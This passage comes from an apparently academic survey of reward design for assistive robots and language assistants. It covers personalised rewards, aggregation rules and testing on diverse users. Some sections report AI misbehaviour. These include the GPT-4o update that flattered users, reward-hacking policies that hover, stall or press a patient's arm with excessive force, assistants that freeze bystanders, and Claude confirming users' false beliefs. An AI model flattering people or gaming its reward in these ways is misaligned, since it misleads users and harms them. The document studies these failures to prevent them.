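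The condition held in all of Kang's simulations, each of which had at least ten users, so they don't show what happens when it fails. In the online experiment, the fastest of three runs made its last mistake after about 103,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. Robot designers face a shortage of participants instead. A study with ten participants, like the one by Shankar and colleagues, can cover at most ten directions of taste, and perhaps fewer if the participants have similar impairments.

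### When the same click means different things

The users discussed so far want different things, but they all express their preferences by picking an option. Many systems receive only indirect signals, such as clicks, and people use those signals differently. *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, a 2023 AIhub article by two researchers about their own work, illustrates this with a dog that wags its tail when dinner arrives and a cat that wags its tail in outrage.

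Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer the hidden reward and learn a good policy at the same time. It assumes that random actions rarely satisfy the user and that the user's signals depend consistently on how satisfied they are. Signals that are rare under random actions are therefore likely to indicate satisfaction.

The personalised version, IGL-P, learns which signals are rare for each kind of user. If one reader puts a laughing emoji on 30 per cent of randomly chosen news stories and another on 2 per cent, a fixed reward of 1 per emoji would treat the first reader as fifteen times as pleased. IGL-P would instead treat the first reader's emoji as ordinary and the second reader's as a sign of something unusual.

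Unusual reactions can also be bad. Earlier versions had only two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied, so they could misclassify a rare sign of fear as satisfaction and learn to cause more of it. IGL-P has three states and uses a few labelled examples to tell very good reactions from very bad ones.

AIhub reports that in a large experiment on recommending images to Windows users, IGL-P received as much positive feedback as Microsoft's existing system and less negative feedback. Engineers had tuned the existing system's reward by hand over many years. On data from Facebook news pages, earlier versions of Facebook's reward served some types of reader better than others, while IGL-P served all of them about equally well.

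The approach might help people who control devices with their eyes or muscle signals, since a twitch can be a command from one person and a spasm in another. But to find out which signals are rare, the agent has to try actions that mostly don't please the user. Such actions do little harm when the agent is choosing news stories, but can do much more when it is moving a robotic arm near somebody's face.

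### Objections to personalised rewards

One objection is that the evidence relies too much on simulated people. Datasets of real people's choices also have a gap, as Bose and colleagues explain. Researchers can hide some of a person's recorded choices and try to predict them, but they can't ask that person about newly written answers. They often use another language model as the judge instead, as in one of Lee and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5.1 read users' profiles and judged which answers suited them. Such judges tend to favour majority tastes. PReF also did well with real people, and PRISM and TL;DR record real choices, which partly answers the objection. But the gains on those two datasets are much smaller than in the simulations, so the objection still has force.

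Privacy is a second concern, because a detailed record of someone's preferences can reveal their health, politics or habits. Federated learning, the setting that Kim studied, keeps each person's data on their own device and sends only model updates to a central server. Weighted sums suit this setting well, since a device could download the shared base rewards and fit a few weights locally. Some risk remains, because the weights summarize the person's preferences and the base rewards still have to be trained on somebody's data.

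Personalised rewards may also encourage flattery. If a user often chooses answers that agree with them, the learned reward will give weight to agreement. A pooled reward can have the same fault when most people like agreement, but a personal one can tailor the flattery to the individual. The designer can keep accuracy among the terms shared by all users, in line with the exception that Shirali and colleagues make for questions of truth. If accuracy adds 3 to every user's reward and agreement adds at most 2, a true answer that contradicts the user still scores higher than a false one that pleases them. The designer then has to measure accuracy using something other than users' preferences.

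A personalised reward can also become outdated as a user's preferences change. Sun and colleagues note that the same person's preferences shift with experience and circumstances, and Lee and colleagues leave adapting to such changes for future work. To adapt, an agent can give older choices less weight. Suppose a user preferred long answers 20 times and has since preferred short ones five times. If all the choices count equally, long answers have 80 per cent of the weight. If each choice counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, short answers have 67 per cent. This is especially easy when the agent adapts from examples in the prompt, because it can drop the oldest ones.

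Forgetting old evidence only helps if new evidence arrives. An agent that is sure a user likes long answers may stop offering short ones, so the user has no chance to show that their taste has changed. The agent can avoid this by occasionally offering something outside the user's profile, or by letting the user see and change the weights. The second option is hard when the weights belong to base rewards that have no natural names.

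## Choosing when users or bystanders want incompatible things

Fitting a separate reward to each user settles the disagreement about the cup, as long as the arm serves one person at a time and can identify that person. It doesn't help when one behaviour has to serve several people, such as when A, B and C share an arm with a single setting or use an agent that can't tell them apart. Helping one person can also harm another, as when an arm clears C's side of the table by pushing everything onto her neighbour's. In these cases the designer needs a rule for weighing people against each other.

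### Three rules for one cup

Averaging the scores in the cup example selects handing over control, which gives A, B and C scores of 3, 4 and 10. A max-min rule selects the behaviour whose lowest score is highest, which is the compromise, because it gives everyone 5. The Borda rule also selects the compromise. Each person gives 3 points to their favourite of the four behaviours, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and none to the last. The compromise is everyone's second choice and gets 6 points, against 5 for handing over control, 4 for the slow delivery and 3 for the fast one.

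| Rule | Choice | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Handing over control | How much a point for A matters compared with a point for C |
| Max-min | Compromise | Whether A at 3 points is worse off than C at 5 |
| Borda | Compromise | How each person ranks the same list of behaviours |

Suppose C marks more harshly and gives every option 3 points less. Every average falls by 1, so handing over control still has the highest. But the compromise now gives C only 2 points, while the lowest score for handing over control is A's 3, so max-min switches to handing over control. C would answer every comparison as before because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons reveal only differences. A designer who learns rewards from comparisons and then applies max-min therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each person. One solution is to measure how far each person falls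 short of their own favourite. Handing over control leaves A 7 points short, while the compromise leaves nobody more than 5 points short, wherever the zeros are set. These shortfalls still depend on how much a point represents for each person.

The Borda rule avoids both problems but is sensitive to the list of options. Suppose the designer expands the list to six behaviours by adding two clumsier ways of handing over control, which everyone ranks just below the original. The original then gets 11 points and the compromise gets 10, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

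Averaging seems easiest to defend when each person gains on some occasions and loses on others, and max-min when the same person would lose every time. But max-min can be extreme, since it would lower 99 people from 9 points to 2 to raise one person from 1 to 1.1.

### The rule inside a pooled reward

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons is using a version of the Borda rule, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens when the reward model lacks relevant information, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity, the instructions they received or their random errors.

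In their illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Each user's utility for an option differs from the average by some amount, and these differences must be independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The cup example doesn't meet this condition, because everyone gives the compromise 5 while scores for handing over control range from 3 to 10. When the condition fails, even unlimited anonymous comparisons may not be enough to recover the ranking by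 average utility.

Their remedy is to learn a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When the model learned from only one kind of judgement, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When it learned from both kinds mixed, the figure fell to 53 per cent. A designer could use such a drop as a warning that a single score hides a conflict.

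A designer can also use the range to choose more cautiously. On prompts written to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. One version of the new model did so 13.4 per cent of the time when it scored each answer by the bottom hundredth of its range. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. If the range reflects differences between users, scoring by its lower end comes close to max-min and doesn't require the designer to sort people into groups. But random errors also widen the range, so the method may penalise an option that people find hard to judge.

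### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues proved their distortion bound by constructing a population in which every option wins half its comparisons. Suppose 20 per cent of users value option X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80 per cent value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. X has an average utility of 0.20, and every other option has 0.08. With β = 5, the minority almost always chooses X and the majority chooses it about 38 per cent of the time, so X wins half its comparisons, just as the other options do. No method can tell from single comparisons which option is X, even though X is 2.5 times as good on average.

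Gölz and colleagues then ask which methods reach this limit. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a reward model and instead looks for a policy whose outputs win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival policy. At β = 5, it guarantees about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility, while the proven guarantee for a pooled reward is only about 16 per cent.

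These are worst cases. In the cup example, Nash learning would choose the compromise, because the compromise beats each of the other behaviours in pooled comparisons. The pooled reward also picks the compromise, so Nash learning does no better here. The compromise's average of 5 is 88 per cent of the best possible average, 5.67.

The difference can be much larger when developers keep a trained model close to the one they started from, as is standard for language models. The pooled reward's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if developers choose the two options in each pair together rather than independently.

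An arm could run into the same problem. Suppose it can deliver in two ways, P and Q, and users mostly compare each with delivery by a skilled human carer. Of these users, 97 per cent value the carer at 1, P at 0.2 and Q at 0, while the other 3 per cent value Q at 1 and both P and the carer at 0. With β = 5, P wins 3.2 per cent of its comparisons with the carer and Q wins 3.6 per cent, so a reward fitted mainly to these comparisons scores Q higher. The arm then chooses Q, which has an average value of 0.03 across users, over P, which averages 0.19. If users had compared P and Q directly, they would have chosen P 71 per cent of the time. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares only policies the agent is allowed to use. A designer who keeps the pooled reward can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons between behaviours the agent can perform.

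### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to language models. The method first sorts people into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains one policy for everybody, updating it in each round to raise the reward of the group with the lowest expected reward.

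They also proved a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single pooled reward. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In their experiments with two equal groups of simulated users, a pooled reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8 per cent of the time and the second's 70.4 per cent. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 71.6 and 42.0 per cent, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

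The table shows how often GPT-4, which also simulated the users, judged a language model's answers better than those of the untrained original. Each row is a different pair of groups.

| Pair of groups | Max-min, majority | Max-min, minority | Pooled at 10:1, majority | Pooled at 10:1, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

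The minority gains 10 to 15 points, and the majority loses nothing. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the minority gains in all three pairs. The absence of any loss to the majority is harder to generalise from. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A review can be both, so a single policy could satisfy everyone once training gave weight to the minority's preference. No delivery of the cup satisfies A, B and C at once, so max-min would have to lower somebody's score.

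*MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to the more common approach of maximising a weighted sum of rewards, and notes that both have practical limitations. Max-min amounts to using whichever weights make the policy score lowest. In the cup example, weights of 0.45 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.22 for C are enough to make the compromise the best behaviour. Choosing between averaging and max-min is therefore partly a choice about how much C's strong preference should count.

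### When people can gain by misreporting

The example so far assumes that everyone answers honestly, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule gives people a reason not to. Suppose C ranks the slow delivery second and the compromise, her real second choice, last. The compromise falls to 4 points, and handing over control ties with the slow delivery at 5. If a coin toss breaks the tie, C can expect 6.5 points instead of 5.

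Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard's theorem shows that any deterministic rule must let one person dictate the result, allow only two possible outcomes, or sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) look for a way around the theorem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They extend the assistance game to one agent that helps several people, who may want very different things. The agent watches people work instead of asking them what they want. If people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences, and being honest is best for each person whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues call such a game collegial.

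For example, suppose B can earn 10 points by doing the work she cares about, or 6 by doing other work that misleads the agent. If misleading it raises the value of its help to her from 5 to 8, she gains 3 points from its help but loses 4 from her own work, so she has no reason to mislead it. If her own work were worth only a tenth as much, she would lose only 0.4 points and still gain 3. This is a serious limitation for assistive robots. People with severe paralysis can do little of the work themselves, so the condition may be hardest to meet for them.

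### Harm to bystanders

Bystanders usually have no say at all, since designers collect commands and comparisons from users. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures what happens to a bystander's control when an agent helps only its user. It defines bystander disempowerment as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

Here J_B is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, and the reference assistant in the experiments acts at random. If the bystander's total is 12 bits with the random assistant and 9 with the trained one, the trained assistant has disempowered them by 3 bits. The measure can detect harm that a count of reachable states would miss, such as when a bystander still ends up in every room but only because other people open the doors.

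The experiments used 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a bystander each walked to their own goals while an assistant moved boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other pursued the user's goal. The paper calls the second approach goal inference, but the assistant was told the goal, so its effects on the bystander didn't come from wrong guesses. The table shows the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

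| What the assistant could do | Maximised user's empowerment | Pursued user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants reduced the bystander's control in several ways. Some pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left them there.

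Even a small loss of control counts as disempowerment, so an assistant that was no better or worse for bystanders than a random one might score close to 50 per cent. Against that baseline, only the 96 per cent rate is clearly alarming, and the rates of 31 and 27 per cent suggest that maximising the user's empowerment often helped the bystander too. The rates are also weak evidence about real homes, because the program that generated the layouts boxed in the user and kept the bystander's path clear.

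The power to freeze the bystander for three steps affected the two objectives differently. The paper's hypothesis is that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The assistant that maximises empowerment calculates the user's control by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for those movements and gains less by stopping them. The rise from 58 to 96 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the fall from 31 to 27 per cent could easily be. The random assistant can also freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline for comparison. If the hypothesis is right, a simplification in the calculation protects the bystander, and a more accurate model of their movements might remove that protection.

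An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The paper tested this in 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. Maximising the user's empowerment alone disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The paper weights the two people equally and offers no principled way to choose other weights.

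### Counting everybody's power

Adding up bits of empowerment has the same weakness as averaging utilities. A sum of 3 bits for C and none for her neighbour beats 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that favours the more equal result. It uses a measure of power based on how likely a person is to reach each possible goal, the same idea that avoided rewarding useless switches. If W_h is person h's power in bits, the agent's reward at each step is

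U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW_h))^η

with the sum taken over everyone affected. The parameter ξ controls how strongly the objective favours people with little power. When ξ is close to 0, it ranks outcomes almost as adding the bits would, and when ξ is very large, it approaches max-min. Setting η above 1 also discourages the agent from trading low power now for high power later.

Heitzig and Potham choose a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power. With ξ = 1, the sum is 1.125 when C has 3 bits and her neighbour has none, and 1 when they have 1 bit each. The agent prefers the smaller sum, so it chooses 1 bit each. Raising C's power to 10 bits while her neighbour still has none lowers the sum to 1.001, which is still above 1, and no gain for C is large enough to make up for her neighbour's loss.

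The objective also gives the agent a reason to make promises. When it predicts what people will do, it assumes they expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. If an arm commits to staying still while C's hand is near the cup, she can plan on reaching for the cup safely, so her measured power goes up, and the agent doesn't need to know whether she wants the cup.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the 2026 successor, derives a similar formula from axioms. One requires the total to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as their order doesn't reverse. Under another, some losses of power are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Because each person's chance of reaching a goal lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. This partly solves the problem of comparing people,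 but it requires counting every goal alike, so being able to drink counts for no more than being able to move a spoon, and being able to annoy a neighbour also counts as power.

If the agent's model of how people pursue their goals is wrong, the agent can also help the wrong person, for example because it underestimates somebody who speaks slowly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the objective might be safer than maximising utility directly. They support this with theory and stylised examples, and the 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

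Under the anonymity axiom, it makes no difference who holds the power. This may be the hardest axiom to accept for an assistive agent. Suppose C has 2 bits of power and a visitor has 1. With ξ = 1, giving C another bit lowers the sum by 0.125, while giving the visitor one lowers it by 0.25. If an arm that C bought to help her drink could give either of them one more bit, it would therefore help the visitor first. Doubling C's weight in the sum would make the two reductions equal, but the designer would then again be deciding how much more the user should count than everyone else.

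## Testing the reward on people it was not designed for

The agent will eventually meet someone whose tremor, habits or tastes the design did not account for, however carefully the designer weighs people against each other. It makes sense to start testing where mistakes do the least harm. The agent works first with simulated users that have different faults, then with held-out users, then with real users over weeks, and finally in deployment, where someone has to keep monitoring it.

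### What an average hides

Suppose an arm serves 5 per cent of its users badly. If a researcher recruits 20 people at random, the chance of including none of those users is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. With 60 people it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. A single failure could still be mistaken for a coincidence, and the researcher needs about 93 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least two of those users.

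Assuming that a study recruits users at random is optimistic, because the people a robotic arm serves worst may tire too quickly to take part. If they make up 5 per cent of users and are half as likely as others to join, a study of 60 people has a 21 per cent chance of including none of them.

Even when a study includes these people, its average may not show how badly the agent serves them. Suppose 95 users in 100 get their drink in 92 per cent of attempts and the other five in 20 per cent, for an average of 88.4 per cent. A new set of weights raises the first group to 94 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average rises to 89.3 per cent, so a designer who looks only at the average will adopt the change.

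The designer should therefore report results for each user and for the worst-served group, choosing the groups (by impairment or type of controller, say) before the test. The designer should also retest the lowest scorers to see which of them the arm really fails, because some may have scored low by chance. If 60 users all have a true success rate of 90 per cent and each makes five attempts, about five will succeed three times or fewer.

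### Rewards fitted to the designer's own setup

Designers mostly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed theirs. All who replied, covering eight publications, had adjusted weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that 92 per cent of 24 experts also used trial and error, and then studied how this affects the reward.

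Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 rewards and ranked them by how well the resulting agents stayed fed. When they changed the learning algorithm or one of its settings, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

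They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for the same world. Of these, 68 per cent overfitted the reward to their chosen algorithm or settings, and 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. Many had scored each situation by how good it looked, but the algorithm adds up the scores. An arm that earns 1 point for each second it holds a cup near the user's mouth, and 10 points when the user drinks and the trial ends, does best by holding the cup there and never letting them drink. The Lunar Lander copilot that hovered had much the same fault.

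The experiment involved no users, so it doesn't show that designers overfit to people. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if some other reward does worse in the designer's own setup but better across the full range of setups. This definition extends easily to users. A reward that scores 90 with the designer's five testers and 60 with everyone else is overfitted if another reward would have scored 85 with the testers and 80 with everyone else.

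*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The agent stays uncertain about what the designer wanted in other situations, so it acts cautiously in them. This gives some protection when an assistive arm is used in an unfamiliar room, but the arm may do very little for a user the designer did not anticipate.

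### Simulated users with different faults

A single simulated user is a poor test because whether an assistant helps can depend on why the user struggles. In the Lunar Lander study, a reward bonus for the pilot's control helped a simulated pilot that made random errors but did not help a slow one.

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) tested robots on simulated users unlike those in training. In one task, a robot arm has to move a person to a target that only the person knows, and must work out the target's position from how the person pushes back. The 36 training users had targets in three quarters of a circle, and the 12 test users had them in the remaining quarter. In the other task, a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair scratches an itch on the user's arm, and the test users had itches on a part of the arm where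 no training user had one.

The table compares two of their methods, with rewards scaled by an oracle's. PALM learns a compact description of each user by predicting the user's next movement. The plain network turns the recent history directly into robot actions.

| Task | PALM, familiar users | PALM, new users | Plain network, familiar users | Plain network, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
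| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| The same, with more and less active users | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

For itches along a line, a designer who tested only on familiar users would choose the plain network, which did about half as well as PALM with new users. For itches anywhere on the arm, a third method scored highest with familiar users (0.70) and lowest with new ones (0.31). PALM improved further when it kept learning from a new user's movements, which requires no reward from the user.

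The new users differed from the old ones in only one respect, which the experimenters chose, so real people would probably be a harder test. He and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that nobody yet has a systematic way to generate realistic and varied human motion.

Simulation can also expose a bad reward, if the designer measures the right things. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot on it and revises it. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75 per cent of the task's standard reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The task comes from Assistax, which has a separate reward for human preferences, and the policy scored badly on that reward.

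Someone watching a video could easily miss this. Two of the paper's authors rated recordings for whether the robot had done its task. Their ratings tracked the benchmark's scores well for ordinary manipulation (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the caregiving tasks (0.36), probably because video doesn't show force. They also agreed with each other more about whether a robot had finished than about whether it had moved naturally. Two raters are very few, but an onlooker's rating seems a weak substitute for a force sensor's reading or the judgment of the person receiving care.

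When a trained agent behaves oddly, the cause may be the training rather than the reward. The same paper separated the two for humanoid robots that were meant to walk. The experimenters hand-wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained ones. Because the hand-written policies involved no training, the reward must have been at fault.

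Designers also have to choose which simulated users to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for driving situations that would most help a designer correct a faulty reward, and this worked better than picking the situations that looked hardest. One useful case was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led to a crash. For an assistive arm, the equivalent might be a user with a slight tremor and a slight delay, whom a designer focused on severe tremors would not think to simulate.

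### Held-out users

To hold out a user, the designer must set aside all of that person's data, not just some of their trials. PReF, for instance, was far less accurate for new simulated users than for those it had learned from. Holding out a whole type of user, such as everyone who steers with eye movements, is an even stricter test, and it is useful because a new customer may be the first of their type. Once a designer changes a weight because of what held-out users did, those users have influenced the design, so the next version must be tested on different users.

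Held-out users can test a reward before any robot has trained on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a person's preferences between behaviours match those that a reward implies. A simple version counts the pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank in the same order. Suppose a reward ranks the four ways of delivering the cup as the Borda rule did, with the compromise first, then handing over control, then the slow delivery, then the fast one. Of the six possible pairs, C would order five the same way as the reward, B four, and A only three, the average for random guessing. The check takes each person a few minutes, but according to the paper, it is only as reliable as the preferences people report.

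Developers of language assistants often test on simulated users instead of held-out people. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) argues that simulators show assistants a narrow range of behaviour, so the assistants do poorly with people the simulators underrepresent. It trains a small model to describe what a real user wanted separately from how the user behaved, which lets a developer combine one person's behaviour with a task that person never tried. Simulations based on these descriptions were more faithful and more varied than those based on descriptions by much larger commercial models, though they still start from recorded conversations with real people.

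### Real users and the control they want

Studies of real users have to measure control as well as success. Suppose B and C both get their drink 19 times out of 20, but the arm changes 10 per cent of B's commands and 60 per cent of C's. C, who wanted to steer, has reason to be unhappy. The designer can log how often the arm departs from the user's command and how often the user then pushes against it. A correction may be welcome if the user goes along with it, but probably isn't if they fight it.

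Users need to be asked separately how much control they felt, because their behaviour can be misleading. In the coding study, for example, most participants preferred the assistant from which they accepted fewer suggestions.

There is little evidence about how much autonomy people with motor impairments want from a feeding robot, except that the ten participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study showed no clear preference. Dennler and colleagues conclude from earlier research that users can feel a loss of agency when an assistive robot is fully autonomous. They also report that letting people personalise robots for eating, reaching and handovers has improved the robots' performance and people's opinion of them.

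With only ten people, even a strong preference is hard to detect. If each had chosen between a more and a less autonomous robot, nine would have had to agree before the result was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02, compared with 0.11 for eight). Individuals may also have strong preferences when the group average shows none. Ten people who all answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 have the same average as five who answer 1 and five who answer 7, but a single middle setting would suit nobody in the second group. A designer who doesn't know which case applies should let users set the level of autonomy themselves.

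How people's reactions change over time is harder to study. In the coding study and the study of ranked robot motions, people spent only minutes at a time with each method. Sessions that short can't show whether people get used to an override or resent it more after a hundred meals.

### When approval became the reward

Language assistants have reached the last stage, deployment, on a very large scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

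Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. That could happen if, for example, an honest answer led a flattering one by 0.4 under the old reward and each of three changes cut the lead by 0.15. After any one change, the honest answer would still lead by 0.25. After all three, the flattering answer would lead by 0.05, and an agent that maximises the reward would choose it.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since said that such problems can block a launch even when the numbers look good.

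The trial measured approval, which was also part of the reward, so it could hardly have shown that approval was the wrong thing to reward. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users and also blames too much attention to short-term feedback. This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

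### Measuring agency in deployed assistants

Approval can't show whether an assistant leaves people in charge, so researchers have tried to measure that directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they believe support a person's agency. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 3,000 simulated requests and helped filter them down to 500. Another model scored each answer, starting from 10 points and deducting points for listed faults.

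| Behaviour | Average score of the 25 models |
|---|---|
| Respects unusual values instead of steering the user away from them | 42.1% |
| Corrects false information that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helps a student to learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to act as a partner or personal professional | 33.0% |
| Asks when a request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |

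No developer's models did well at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. Newer models did not always score higher. On declining close relationships, the Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

When 468 people marked 900 of the answers, the marking model's scores matched their average better than individual people's scores did (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). That supports the marking, but it also shows how little people agree about what agency requires. All the requests were single messages in English, and many of the unusual values were very odd, such as a passion for palindromes. Developers have since released newer models.

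The benchmark itself treats all users the same. It deducts points whenever a model guesses instead of asking, though Sturgeon and colleagues admit that an experienced user may prefer a quick guess, as User A certainly would. They advise developers not to train on the scores, which seems right, because an assistant trained on them would question A about every cup.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. This kind of disempowerment is different from the bystander's loss of control on the grid. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. Software then grouped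 and summarised them, so no researcher read a user's messages.

Potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant often confirmed what the user already believed, including stories of persecution. Signs that a user had adopted such a belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues expect the actual rates of harm to be higher, because few people come back to report a regret.

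Here too, the rates for particular topics differ widely from the average. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. Severe cases are also too rare for a pilot study to detect reliably. A developer would have to examine about 3,900 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one with severe potential for false beliefs.

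In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when people had acted or judged against their own values, which they often said they regretted. A reward based on ratings given at the time would therefore favour some of the conversations that a developer most wants to prevent. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show that people would have liked a more careful answer less.

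Several authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the results may not hold for other assistants. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates are best read as rough estimates.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

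Different faults can cause similar symptoms, and raising the wrong weight may make the agent's behavior worse. The table lists some common symptoms, each with a check that helps identify the cause.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the reward | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops short or never moves | A penalty outweighs the reward for finishing | Compute the reward for a delivery that a carer steers, and compare it with standing still |
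| The agent hovers or waits | It earns reward at every step for not finishing | Lengthen the trial and see whether it waits longer |
| The agent helps with the wrong thing | The list of goals or the model of the user is wrong | Tell the agent the true goal; if it still fails, look elsewhere |
| A few users do very badly | One set of weights covers people who want different things | Fit the weights to one of those users alone and retest |
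| Success is high and felt control is low | Overriding the user costs the agent too little | Raise that cost and see whether success survives |
| Ratings are high and people later regret the help | Approval stands in for benefit | Ask the same people again a week later |

In the earlier example, if each step near the face carries a penalty of 2.5, a delivery by the gentler route earns −0.52 and standing still earns 0. If an arm trained with this penalty never moves, further training would only make it stand still more reliably. With a penalty of 0.15, the same delivery earns 4.18, so an arm that still doesn't move has failed to learn, and the designer should work on the training and leave the penalty alone.
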